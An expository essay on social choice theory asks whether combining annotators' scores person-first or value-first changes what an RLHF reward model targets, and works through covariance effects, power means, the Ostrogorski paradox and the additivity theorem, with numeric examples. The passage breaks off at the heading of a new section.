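# Does the order of aggregating across people and across values change what an AI should optimize?

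## The two orders of aggregation, and a case where they disagree

Social choice theory studies aggregation, the combining of many people's preferences, judgments or levels of welfare into a single result for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century and credits its rise in the twentieth to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Much of the classic work deals with people who rank candidates or policies as wholes. But people often judge an option on several values, such as helpfulness and safety, and a group then has to combine across values as well as across people. It can do either first, and the order sometimes reverses the result.

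Developers of AI systems face this problem because they train language models on human judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks this method into four steps. First, human annotators rank possible outputs. Where several annotators have ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, the developer trains the language model further so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

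*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model as a function that assigns a number to each pair of a prompt and a response. The model usually learns from comparisons in which an annotator picks the better of two responses. If all annotators share one standard but make occasional mistakes, fitting the function estimates that standard. If they disagree about the standard, fitting becomes a form of preference aggregation, and it fixes trade-offs among competing values whether or not anyone has thought about them.

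### The score table and the weights

Each option has a score table, with a row for each person and a column for each value. Each cell holds a number for how well the option does on that value, either in that person's judgment or for that person. The group has to combine these numbers.

A ranking depends on the scores and on two sets of weights, which set how much each value counts in a person's overall judgment and how much each person counts in the group's. Two people can agree on every score and still rank two options differently if one cares mostly about helpfulness and the other mostly about caution.

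Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of numbers in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked 1,500 people to rate from 0 to 100 how important it is that a language model be factual, fluent, creative and so on. The same people then talked with several models and rated how well their favorite response did on those attributes. Most thought factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed far less on the more subjective attributes. The importance of value alignment, for example, averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. So people's stated weights do differ, but those weights correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for preferring particular responses. Kirk and colleagues think this may come from the design of the task or from the conversations themselves.

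*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a data set from OpenAI, goes into more detail. About 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria for a good answer, prompt by prompt, on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether the person wants the feature or wants the model to avoid it, and the size shows how much they care. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was that the model should present arguments on both sides. These ratings are closer to weights than to scores, because they record how much someone wants a feature, not whether a given answer has it.

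Weights also enter training directly. When a method grades answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, the reward can be a weighted sum of an answer's scores on each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this formula with a subscript for the criterion but none for the person. Applying it therefore requires either combining different people's weights beforehand or using a single party's weights.

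### Along the rows or down the columns

In *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011) explain the two orders using a society of two people. Their numbers measure deprivation, so higher numbers are worse.

| | Health | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The person-first order works along the rows. It combines person 1's two numbers into an overall deprivation, does the same for person 2, and then combines the two results. The value-first order works down the columns. It combines the two health numbers into one figure for the society's health, does the same for education, and then combines those two figures.

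If every step takes a plain average, both orders of aggregation give the same result. The row averages are 0.2 and 0.35, the column averages are 0.25 and 0.3, and each pair averages 0.275.

Plain averages are only one way of combining, though. Write x₁₂ for person 1's score on value 2, and so on. For two people and two values, the general forms are:

- Person-first: G(P₁(x₁₁, x₁₂), P₂(x₂₁, x₂₂))
- Value-first: H(V₁(x₁₁, x₂₁), V₂(x₁₂, x₂₂))

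In one order, P₁ turns person 1's scores into an overall score for that person, and G combines the people's overall scores. In the other, V₁ turns everyone's scores on value 1 into a group score on that value, and H combines the group scores. *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) defines both orders in this nested way for tables of any size, requiring only that the functions be continuous and increase in each input. P₁ and P₂ can differ, so each person's function can use that person's own weights. These conditions seem to leave a lot of freedom, and Li and colleagues observe that researchers mostly settle on one order without discussing the choice.

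An order can also be chosen for convenience. The value-first order needs only separate data on each value, so it can use a health survey of some households and a school survey of others, even if nobody knows which sick people are also uneducated. Pattanaik and colleagues give this as one reason the order is so common in applied work on poverty. CoVal's scoring is also value-first. It averages the ratings of each criterion across people, adjusts for how many people rated it, and adds up the results for the criteria that an answer meets.

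### Ann and Ben

Among the trade-offs that people weigh when they evaluate AI responses, Hitzig and colleagues list caution against helpfulness. Suppose that Ann and Ben assess two answers, A and B, that a chatbot might give to the same question. Ann puts nine tenths of her weight on helpfulness, and Ben puts nine tenths of his on caution. The two score tables, side by side and with the weights in front, look like this:

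| | Weight: helpfulness | Weight: caution | A: helpfulness | A: caution | B: helpfulness | B: caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

In the person-first order, Ann's overall score for A is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and Ben's is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so their average is 9. Answer B gets 6 from each of them, whatever the weights, so its average is 6, three points below A's.

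In the value-first order, A's average helpfulness is (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, and its average caution is (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. The group needs its own weights to combine the two values, and the obvious choice is the average of Ann's and Ben's weights, which is 0.5 for each value. A then scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5. B scores 6 again, so this time B wins.

Ann and Ben both prefer A to B, each giving A an overall score of 9 and B a 6. The value-first order overrules this shared preference, so it breaks the Pareto principle, which in its weak form requires the group to rank one option above another whenever every member strictly prefers it. The person-first order can't break the principle as long as each person's overall score reflects their preferences and the group's score rises with each person's score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle "arguably hard to give up". The encyclopedia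 allows for doubt when people agree for mutually inconsistent reasons, and one could ask whether this applies to Ann and Ben, who like A on opposite grounds.

The example doesn't depend on a precise choice of numbers. Both column averages for A are 5, so the value-first order gives A a 5 under any group weights that sum to one. The two orders would still disagree if B's score, the same in all four cells, were any other number between 5 and 9. Averaging each column loses the fact that each of the two 10s comes from the person who cares most about that value.

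The person-first order has an awkward result too, because the group chooses A even though its pooled scores favor B, 6 to 5, on both helpfulness and caution. A group that took the pooled scores as its considered view would have trouble explaining that choice. A developer who built the reward from the person-first totals would train the chatbot toward answers like A, while using the other totals would train it toward answers like B.

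Ann and Ben are invented, but the clash has been in print for decades. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, discuss it for a decision method in which people state how many times better one option is than another on each criterion. Ramanathan and Ganesh had shown in 1994, with five criteria and three options, that pooling a group's judgments criterion by criterion can put one option on top although every member prefers another. Forman and Peniwati needed only three people, two options and three equally important criteria:

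- On the first criterion, two people hold the second option to be twice as good, and the third person holds the first option to be 99 times as good. The geometric mean of these ratios, the cube root of their product, is 2.91 in favor of the first option.
- The second criterion goes much the same way, with a different person as the outlier.
- On the third criterion all three people favor the second option by nine to one.

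Each person, taking the three criteria together, prefers the second option, but the pooled criteria favor the first. Everyone gives the criteria equal weight here, so the two orders can disagree even without a difference in weights like the one between Ann and Ben.

Forman and Peniwati hold that the Pareto principle applies when people act in their own right, with different value systems, but is irrelevant to a group whose members give up their own preferences for the good of an organization and act as one. They therefore don't conclude that pooling by criterion is a mistake.

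### What a score is about

A 10 from Ann may be a judgment score, which records her view on a question that is the same for everyone, such as whether the answer is accurate. Or it may be a personal-stake score, which measures how well the answer serves her.

Suppose three people rate an answer 8, 8 and 2. If they were rating its accuracy, they can't all be right, and the 2 may be an error whose effect would shrink with more ratings. If each person was rating how far the answer helped with their own problem, all three can be right, and the 2 comes from someone the answer helped little. The average is 6 in both cases, but in the first it is an estimate of the answer's accuracy, while in the second it is a compromise between people who got different amounts of help.

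Voting theory has the same division. Condorcet's jury theorem treats votes as judgments of fact. If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Another defense of majority rule treats votes as expressions of what people want and counts how many of them get it. On this view, the encyclopedia reports, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that a vote does most for total utility when each person's vote counts in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. There is therefore a case for giving extra weight to people who know more in the first kind of vote and to people with more at stake in the second.

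Coyne makes a related distinction between two roles for annotators. They can supply evidence, for instance about whether an output is true, or they can have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. This distinction concerns why a developer should heed annotators at all, while the one between judgments and stakes concerns what their numbers describe. Neither determines the other. A representative panel with real authority might consider only a question common to everyone, such as whether a system should be able to produce a certain output. Coyne also finds that developers rarely make the annotators' role explicit.

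Ann's and Ben's scores can be read as judgments or as personal stakes. As judgments, they contradict each other, because Ann finds A entirely helpful and reckless while Ben finds it useless and perfectly careful. At least one of them must be wrong on each value. As personal stakes, the scores are compatible. A might give Ann all the information she needed but expose her to some risk, while giving Ben no useful information and exposing him to no risk. The arithmetic of the two orders is the same on either reading.

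### Uncertain results, and a tangle of names

An option's outcome is often uncertain, so its score has to reflect the probabilities of the possible outcomes as well as their value. The standard tool is expected utility, where utility is a number for how strongly a person prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an answer has an even chance of being worth 10 or 2 to Ann, its expected utility for her is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

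Expected utility is calculated like a weighted score, with probabilities as the weights, so possible states of the world can replace values in the table. One order calculates each person's expected utility and then combines the results across people. The other combines people's utilities within each state and then averages across states.

Li and colleagues study tables of this kind, but they put the states in rows and the people in columns. Their title refers to "row-first" and "column-first" aggregation, but in a footnote they drop both terms from the formal analysis as ambiguous. Some authors use "row-first" to mean first combining the cells within each row, while others use it for the opposite procedure, first combining the rows with one another inside each column.

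The terms vary in other papers too. Pattanaik and colleagues put people in rows and use "column-first" for pooling each attribute across people. In *The “Column-First” Approach to the Measurement of Social Well-Being and Deprivation*, Pattanaik and Xu (2024) use the term the same way. In *Commentary on “From unidimensional to multidimensional inequality”*, Bosmans (2020) numbers the procedures instead. In *Measuring Inequality of Well-Being with a Correlation-Sensitive Multidimensional Gini Index*, Decancq and Lugo (2009) refer to a double aggregation and derive two indices that differ only in the order of aggregation.

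| Work | Combines within each person first | Combines across people first |
|---|---|---|
| Pattanaik and colleagues | row-first | column-first |
| Bosmans | procedure 2 | procedure 1 |
| Forman and Peniwati | aggregating individual priorities | aggregating individual judgments |
| Li and colleagues, with people in columns and states in rows | column-monotonic aggregation | row-monotonic aggregation |

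From here on, each row represents a person and each column represents a value. "Person-first" refers to the middle column of this table and "value-first" to the right-hand column, even where an author uses different terms.

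## Three reasons why the two orders disagree

Ann and Ben's group chose answer A in the person-first order and B in the value-first order because of how their weights correlated with their scores. The two orders can also disagree because a group combines people by one kind of rule and values by another, or because it takes majority votes, which ignore the margins. Any one of these three causes is enough to reverse the group's choice.

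### Weights that vary with scores

Suppose the group uses the simplest rules, a weighted sum within each person and a plain average across people. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight that person i puts on value j, and xᵢⱼ the score in that cell. Each person's total is Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, and the person-first result is the mean of these totals. Because addition works in any order, averaging wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ over people for each value and then adding up the values gives the same result. In Ann and Ben's example, the value-first order instead multiplied the average weight by the average score, so it used a product of means where the person-first order uses a mean of products.

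To compare them, split every weight into the group's mean weight on that value, w̄ⱼ, and the person's deviation from it, dᵢⱼ. Split every score in the same way into x̄ⱼ and eᵢⱼ. Multiplying out gives:

wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ = w̄ⱼx̄ⱼ + w̄ⱼeᵢⱼ + x̄ⱼdᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

Now average over people. Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear. The average of the last term is the covariance of weights and scores on value j. It is positive if people who care more than average about a value also tend to have above-average scores on it, and negative if they tend to have below-average ones. Adding up over the values gives:

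mean of people's totals = Σⱼ w̄ⱼx̄ⱼ + Σⱼ covⱼ(w, x)

The first sum on the right is the value-first result, so the covariances make up the whole gap.

Ann's weight on helpfulness is 0.4 above the mean of 0.5, and Ben's is 0.4 below it. Ann's score for A's helpfulness is 5 above the mean of 5, and Ben's is 5 below it. The products of these deviations, 0.4 × 5 and (−0.4) × (−5), are both 2, so the covariance is 2. For caution, the signs of all the deviations flip, so the covariance is again 2. Adding both covariances to the value-first result of 5 gives the person-first result of 9. B has a 6 in every cell, so its covariances are zero and it gets 6 either way.

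Another answer, C, does well for each person on the value they care about least. Ann gives it 0 for helpfulness and 10 for caution, and Ben does the reverse. Each gives C an overall score of 1, because its covariances are −2 and −2. C's column averages are 5 and 5, the same as A's, so the value-first order can't distinguish A, which both people rate at 9 overall, from C, which both rate at 1.

The gap is zero if everyone has the same weights, because every dᵢⱼ is then zero, or if everyone has the same scores, because every eᵢⱼ is then zero. Otherwise, it is zero only by coincidence, when weights and scores are uncorrelated or when a positive covariance on one value cancels a negative one on another. A nonzero gap doesn't always change the ranking. Before the covariances are added, A trails B by one point, and A gains four points from them. If B had also gained four, B would have won in both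 orders.

The covariance between weights and scores equals their correlation times their standard deviations, so it can be larger for values whose importance people dispute. Suppose a developer rescaled PRISM's importance ratings to run from 0 to 1 and used them as weights. The weights would have a standard deviation of 0.26 for value alignment but only about 0.15 for factuality. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the weights, value alignment would add 0.5 × 0.26 × 20 = 2.6 points to the gap between the two orders, and factuality would add about 1.5. The real correlation may well be lower, because PRISM's ratings only weakly matched people's later reasons.

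The group can keep the value-first order and still make the two orders agree if it is willing to count people unequally, with each person's score on a value counting in proportion to the weight that person puts on it. A's pooled helpfulness is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 instead of 5, and its pooled caution and total are also 9. This works in general because multiplying such a weighted average by the mean weight gives the mean of wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ. But the group then needs to match each person's weights with their scores, so it can no longer work from separate surveys.

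Whether it should close the gap depends on what the scores measure. If they record personal stakes, the 4 points are a real benefit to Ann and Ben that plain column averages miss. If they record judgments, correct ratings would be identical and have no covariance, so all 4 points come from somebody's mistakes. Counting Ann's view of A's helpfulness nine times as heavily as Ben's would then make sense only if people who care more about a value also judge it better. Sometimes they may, since someone who cares a lot about accuracy might check more claims than other annotators, find more errors and give lower scores, which would make the covariance negative.

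### Different rules for people and for values

The two orders always agree when both stages use sums and everyone shares the same weights. In Forman and Peniwati's example, three people gave three criteria equal weight, but the orders disagreed because the method combines people by a geometric mean and criteria by adding. If the second criterion has the same numbers as the first, and the method uses a geometric mean for the criteria too, both orders favor the second option by the same narrow margin, about 1.02 to 1.

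A starker mismatch arises when a group pays special attention to its worst-off member or to an option's weakest point. Compare two options, P and Q:

| | P: value 1 | P: value 2 | Q: value 1 | Q: value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

One group adds up the values and judges an option by its worst-off person. Another thinks an option is only as good as its weakest value, but averages over people. Each group can apply its pair of rules in either order:

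| Rules | Order | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum the values, take the worst-off person | person-first | 1 | 0.6 | P |
| Sum the values, take the worst-off person | value-first | 0 | 0.6 | Q |
| Take the weakest value, average the people | person-first | 0 | 0.3 | Q |
| Take the weakest value, average the people | value-first | 0.5 | 0.3 | P |

With the first pair of rules, both people have a total of 1 under P, so nobody is badly off. The value-first order adds up the lowest score on each value. Those two zeros belong to different people, so the result of 0 describes an imaginary person who does worst on every value. With the second pair, P leaves each person with 0 on one of the values. The value-first order hides this because, on each value, it averages one person's 1 with the other's 0.

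Ann and Ben's group could repair the value-first order by scoring each column differently, but a group that cares about its worst-off person can't. Li and colleagues show why with an example about money paid at two dates in two possible states, which carries over to people and values. Suppose the group can give one point of value 1 to either person, and person 2 already has two points of value 2. If person 1 gets the new point, the totals are 1 and 2. If person 2 gets it, they are 0 and 3, so the group gives it to person 1. But if person 1 had started with the two points of value 2 instead, the group would have given the new point to person 2. How the group ranks outcomes in the column for value 1 depends on the column for value 2, so scoring the columns separately can't reproduce its ranking.

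The trouble comes from the mismatch and not from the extreme rules themselves. A family of averages called power means makes this easy to see. For positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ, the power mean with exponent p is:

Mₚ = ((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p = 1 is the plain average, and lower exponents give low numbers more influence. The power mean approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0, the smallest number as p goes to minus infinity, and the largest as p goes to plus infinity.

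The two orders agree if the group uses the same exponent p for values and for people. A person's overall score is the pth root of an average of pth powers, and the next stage starts by raising that score to the power p, which undoes the root. Either order therefore gives the average of xᵢⱼᵖ over all the cells, with a single root at the end. The orders also agree in the extreme case, where the group takes minimums, because the lowest row minimum and the lowest column minimum are both the lowest cell in the table. Unequal weights don't change this as long as everyone shares them.

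Mathematicians call this property of a rule bisymmetry. *Collective judgement* (1999) finds all the continuous, strictly increasing rules that have it, and power means are among them. János Aczél announced the result in 1948 but proved it only for two inputs. The paper applies the result to n² evaluators arranged in a square grid and divided into n panels of n members each. With a bisymmetric rule, the group reaches the same verdict whether the panels are the rows or the columns of the grid.

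Matching exponents make the order irrelevant, but which option is better still depends on the exponent p. For any positive p, P gets (1/2)^(1/p) and Q gets 0.3, so P wins if p is above about 0.58 and Q wins below that. The group still has to decide how far a high score in one cell can make up for a low score in another.

Sometimes the units of measurement help with that decision. If scores on different values have no common unit, multiplying everyone's accuracy scores by ten, for example, shouldn't change the ranking. Sprumont (2018), in *Ranking by rating*, studies methods that meet this requirement, treat all options alike, reward higher scores, respond continuously to them, and compare two options without regard to the others. Such a method must rank options by a weighted geometric mean of their scores. A group that also used geometric means across people, with shared weights, would therefore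 get the same result in either order. However, one score near zero can pull the whole result toward zero, no matter how high the other scores are.

When the exponents differ and the two orders disagree, the order that applies the larger exponent first gives the higher number, by Minkowski's inequality. Grey (2015) proves this in *Mixed-norm estimates and symmetric geometric means* for positive exponents and tables with any number of dimensions. To see why, suppose the group takes a plain average over people and a power mean with exponent 2 over values. Each person's row can then be treated as an arrow whose length is the row's power mean. The person-first order averages the lengths of the arrows, while the value-first order averages the arrows and then measures the length of the result. An average of several arrows is never longer than their average length, and it is shorter if they point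 in different directions. Under P, each person's arrow has length 0.71, but the average of the two arrows has length 0.5. Other pairs of positive exponents reduce to a case like this one after all the scores are raised to a suitable power.

The minimum isn't a positive exponent, so it needs a separate argument. Each of a person's scores is at least the lowest score anyone has on that value, so every person's total, including the worst-off person's, is at least the sum of those lowest scores. With "sum the values, take the worst-off person", the person-first result is therefore never lower than the value-first result. Swapping people and values in this argument shows that with "take the weakest value, average the people", the person-first result is never higher. Both results fit the numbers for P.

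Berger and Emmerling (2017), in *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents*, find the same pattern in welfare economics. They measure a distribution by the equal amount that would be just as good, and let aversion to inequality differ between dimensions such as countries and possible states of the world. Welfare is higher when they combine first over the dimension with the lower aversion. In their main case, an aversion of φ corresponds to a power mean with exponent 1 − φ, so this result covers negative exponents too.

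In one of their examples, two countries face two equally likely states. One country consumes 10 units in the first state and 20 in the second, and the other does the reverse. With an inequality aversion of 0.7 between countries and a risk aversion of 2, combining the countries first gives 14.4, while combining the states first gives 13.3. In a second example, one country consumes 15 or 5 and the other always consumes twice as much. With the same aversions, both orders give 10.8. The rows are proportional, so the arrows in the geometric picture all point the same way.

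Economists choose different exponents for different dimensions. In the published values that Berger and Emmerling collected, aversion to inequality between countries or individuals was typically below 1, while aversion to risk was well above 1 and as high as 20. A developer who adds up the criteria in a rubric but wants to protect the worst-off users has the same kind of mismatch.

### Majority votes

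Suppose five annotators compare two answers, X and Y, on three criteria. For each criterion they mark only which answer is better.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Better on most criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Annotator 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Annotator 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Annotator 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Annotator 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

Y wins every criterion by three votes to two. But three of the five annotators find X better on most criteria, so X wins the overall vote by the same margin. This is the Ostrogorski paradox. In its usual form, the annotators are voters, the criteria are political issues, and X and Y are parties. The winning party then governs against the will of 60% of the population on every issue, as Nermuth (1992) puts it in *Two-stage discrete aggregation*. Daudt and Rae named the paradox in 1976 after Moisei Ostrogorski,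 who had complained early in the twentieth century that party programs mix so many issues that nobody can tell which measures a majority supports.

The terminology varies. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) prints the same table but calls it Anscombe's paradox, because the package of majority positions loses to its exact opposite. It keeps Ostrogorski's name for the wider case in which that package loses to at least one other. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) uses Bezembinder and van Acker's definition, which makes the role of the order explicit. A paradox occurs whenever voting by person and voting by issue give different outcomes. Three voters holding XXY, XYX and YYY are enough to produce one, because X wins two of the three voters while Y wins two of the three issues.

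The reversal in the table with five annotators happens because a majority vote records only which option wins, not by how much. Annotators 4 and 5 favor Y on all three criteria, while the other three favor X on only two of the three. Each annotator casts one vote, so X wins 3 to 2 even though Y has 9 of the 15 marks. Neither a covariance nor a mismatch of rules can explain the reversal, because everyone weights the criteria equally and the group uses majority rule at both stages.

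A majority vote can be thought of as an average rounded to all or nothing. Rounding between stages causes the same problem on finer scales. Nermuth gives the example of two students, a woman and a man, who each take four exams in each of five subjects, with 1 as the best grade and 5 as the worst. The university averages each student's grades within a subject and rounds, then averages the subject grades and rounds again. The woman averages 1 in two subjects and 1.75 in the other three, which become 2s. Her subject grades average 1.6, so her overall grade is 2. The man's subject averages all end in a half, and the university rounds halves down, in the student's favor. His subject grades average 1.4, so his overall grade is 1. Yet her 20 exam grades average 1.45 and his average 1.9, so without the intermediate rounding she would have received the 1 and he the 2.

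Nermuth also reads the table of Xs and Ys as an electoral map in which each cell is one voter. With the same votes, Y's party wins all three seats if each column is a constituency, but X's party wins three of the five seats if each row is a constituency.

Large majorities rule out the extreme form of the paradox. Suppose Y has at least three quarters of all the marks. For X to win the overall vote, more than half of the people would have to give X more than half of their own marks. That would be more than a quarter of the total, but X has at most a quarter. This is Wagner's rule of three-fourths. In the five-annotator table Y has only 60%, so the rule does not exclude the paradox there. Baharav and colleagues extend the rule to people who give the issues different weights. If everyone shares the same weights and each single issue has a three-quarters majority, no package can defeat the majority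 positions. Without such a margin, deciding whether some package would beat the majority positions is computationally intractable in general, even with equal weights, so there is probably no fast method for long lists of issues.

Personal weights make this problem worse too. Baharav and colleagues show that if everyone shares one set of weights, there is always a package that agrees with the majority positions on more than half of the total weight and doesn't lose a vote against its opposite. That guarantee no longer holds when the group has even two different sets of weights. In some cases, every package that doesn't lose such a vote is very far from the majority positions.

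A close relative of the Ostrogorski paradox is the discursive dilemma, known from the work of the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Hofer-Szabó, in *Judgment aggregation*, illustrates it with a family that will go hiking only if everyone's mood is right and there is enough time:

| | Time | Mood | Hike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dad | no | yes | no |
| Bob | yes | no | no |
| Mum | yes | yes | yes |
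| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the premise-based procedure, which is value-first, the family votes on each condition, draws the conclusion from the results, and goes hiking. In the conclusion-based procedure, which is person-first, each member draws a conclusion, the family votes on those conclusions, and it stays at home.

The two paradoxes differ in how the columns combine. In the Ostrogorski paradox, each person settles the overall question by a majority of issues, and a party can win despite losing on the issues without logical contradiction. In the family's case, the answer to the overall question follows by definition from the other two answers, so the family contradicts itself if it adopts all three majority verdicts. The hike also uses two different rules. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, "both conditions hold" is the minimum of the two cells, while the family combines its members'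 answers by majority.

Mood and time are questions with right answers here, so we can compare how often each procedure reaches the right decision. Suppose each family member judges each condition correctly with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. If both conditions hold, voting on the conditions gives the right decision 80% of the time, and voting on the hike gives it 70% of the time. If only one holds, voting on the hike is slightly more accurate, at 93% compared with 91%. Neither order is always more reliable, so the choice depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

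Could a better voting rule escape these paradoxes? Nermuth proves that no reasonable one can. The theorem covers any finite, ordered list of grades, such as no and yes or F to A, and allows different rules at different stages. Each rule has to satisfy three conditions:

- If all the inputs are the same grade, the result is that grade.
- Swapping the inputs around doesn't change the result.
- Raising an input never lowers the result.

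Working along the rows and working down the columns then agree on every table only if all the rules are degenerate in the same way. A degenerate rule depends only on the lowest and highest grades that occur. One grade in that range dominates, and it becomes the result no matter how few inputs have it. With only two possible grades, this amounts to a veto. If Y is dominant, X wins only when all 15 marks are for X, so one annotator's mark on one criterion can outweigh the other 14.

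The disagreement between the two orders depends on these conditions. If the group drops the second one, it can let annotator 1's mark on criterion 1 decide everything, and the order will make no difference. If it drops the third, it can use a rule under which Y wins whenever Y has an odd number of votes. This rule gives the same result in both orders for tables with an odd number of rows and columns, but an extra vote for Y can make Y lose.

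A more practical solution is to avoid rounding. Nermuth notes that if scores are continuous, taking plain averages at every stage gives the same result in both orders. For the five annotators, this means keeping the full tally of 9 marks to 6 until the end, so Y wins. This works only if all five weight the criteria alike. With personal weights, Ann and Ben's covariances reappear.

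## Why only additive rules can be computed in both orders

Power means with matching exponents give the same result in both orders, and so does a full tally of votes without rounding. These rules all rank options by adding up the cells of the score table, sometimes after transforming each cell. A power mean adds pth powers, and a geometric mean in effect adds logarithms. A theorem that builds on work by the economists André Nataf and William Gorman shows that only rules of this kind give the same result in both orders, provided that the ranking is continuous and every cell always matters.

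In Nataf's 1948 problem about production, as Li and colleagues explain, the table's rows were producers and its columns were inputs. An economist can calculate each producer's output and then combine the outputs, or pool each input across producers and calculate total output from the pooled inputs. Nataf found that the two methods can agree only if there are no interactions, meaning that the trade-off between any two cells never depends on the rest of the table.

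### Four conditions and a sum

Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, prove a very general version. They start with a ranking of tables that is complete, so that the group can compare any two tables, and transitive, so that it never goes in circles. They then add four conditions. Here is what each one means for people and values, along with a rule that breaks it when scores are positive:

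| Condition | Meaning | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A small enough change in the scores can't overturn a strict preference | Compare the lowest cells, then break ties by the next lowest, and so on |
| Cell monotonicity | Raising one score and leaving the others alone makes the option better | Rank options by their lowest cell |
| Separable rows | If two options differ only in one person's scores, the group can rank them without looking at anyone else's | Multiply the group's total on value 1 by its total on value 2 |
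| Separable columns | If two options differ only in the scores on one value, the group can rank them without looking at the other values | Multiply person 1's total by person 2's total |

If a ranking meets all four conditions, each cell has a continuous, increasing function uᵢⱼ, and the group prefers whichever option has the higher

Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ)

The sum of these functions still represents the same ranking if we multiply all of them by the same positive number or add a constant to any of them, but not if we change them in any other way. The ranking therefore determines how much Ann's helpfulness score counts relative to Ben's, and a developer can't change that by describing the same ranking differently.

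The condition on rows is closely related to the Pareto principle, but it only requires the group to have some fixed ranking of each person's possible rows. That ranking doesn't have to match the person's own preferences.

Li and colleagues show that, given continuity and cell monotonicity, a group can compute its ranking person-first exactly when the rows are separable, and value-first exactly when the columns are. For example, Ann's scores for answer A were 10 for helpfulness and 0 for caution. If the rows are separable, the group can replace both scores with a single number, entered in both of her cells, that is just as good as the original pair. With her weights, this number is 9. The replacement works whatever Ben's scores are, so 9 can serve as Ann's overall score. The same argument applies to columns. A group that can use both orders must therefore have separable rows and columns, which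 makes its rule a sum.

A group that multiplies people's totals can't pool each value on its own, for the same reason as a group that protects its worst-off person. If person 1 has 1 point on value 2 and person 2 has 4, the group prefers scores of 3 and 1 on value 1 to scores of 1 and 3, because 4 × 5 = 20 is more than 2 × 7 = 14. If their scores on value 2 were swapped, it would prefer 1 and 3. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because it turns the product into a sum of the logarithms of people's totals, not a sum over cells.

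### Why the conditions force a sum

The proof for two people and two values is short. Label the cells as follows:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | a | b |
| Person 2 | c | d |

The conditions make four pairs of cells separable: the rows {a, b} and {c, d}, and the columns {a, c} and {b, d}. Gorman proved in 1968 that if two separable sets overlap and every cell matters, their union and their intersection are separable too. Applying this result repeatedly covers the rest of the table:

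- The row {a, b} and the column {a, c} share only a, so a is separable on its own. The same goes for every other cell.
- The union of {a, b} and {a, c} is {a, b, c}, so this set of three is separable, and so are the other sets of three.
- The sets {a, b, d} and {a, c, d} share {a, d}, so this diagonal is separable. The other diagonal follows in the same way.

Every set of cells is now separable. Gérard Debreu proved that a continuous ranking with this property can be represented as a sum over the cells.

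The surprising step is the one about diagonals. None of the four conditions mentions the trade-off between, say, Ann's helpfulness and Ben's caution, yet together they prevent it from depending on the other two cells. Exchange rates make this easier to see if the ranking is smooth. Let rate(a, b) be the number of points in cell b that make up for the loss of one point in cell a, for very small changes. The group can trade a for d by way of b or by way of c, and the result has to be the same:

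rate(a, d) = rate(a, b) × rate(b, d) = rate(a, c) × rate(c, d)

Because the rows and columns are separable, each rate on the right depends only on the scores in the two cells it compares. The product through b therefore doesn't depend on the score in c, and the product through c doesn't depend on the score in b. Both products equal rate(a, d), so it can depend only on the scores in a and d.

The sum follows from one more division. Since rate(a, b) = rate(a, d) / rate(b, d), and the left side doesn't involve d, we can fix d at any number, which makes rate(a, b) a function of a divided by a function of b. A sum has exchange rates of this form, because the rate between two cells is the slope of one cell's function divided by the slope of the other's.

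Nataf's proof also relied on smoothness. Mongin and Pivato don't assume smoothness or that every conceivable table is possible. On any open set of tables, their conditions give a sum near each table. Joining these local sums into a single one requires the set to be connected in several technical senses. A set defined by a range of allowed scores for each cell always meets these requirements.

The argument needs at least two rows and two columns. If each person has only one score, a row and a column never overlap without one containing the other, so the theorem doesn't apply and the group can give extra weight to its worst-off member.

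### One ranking, or two given procedures

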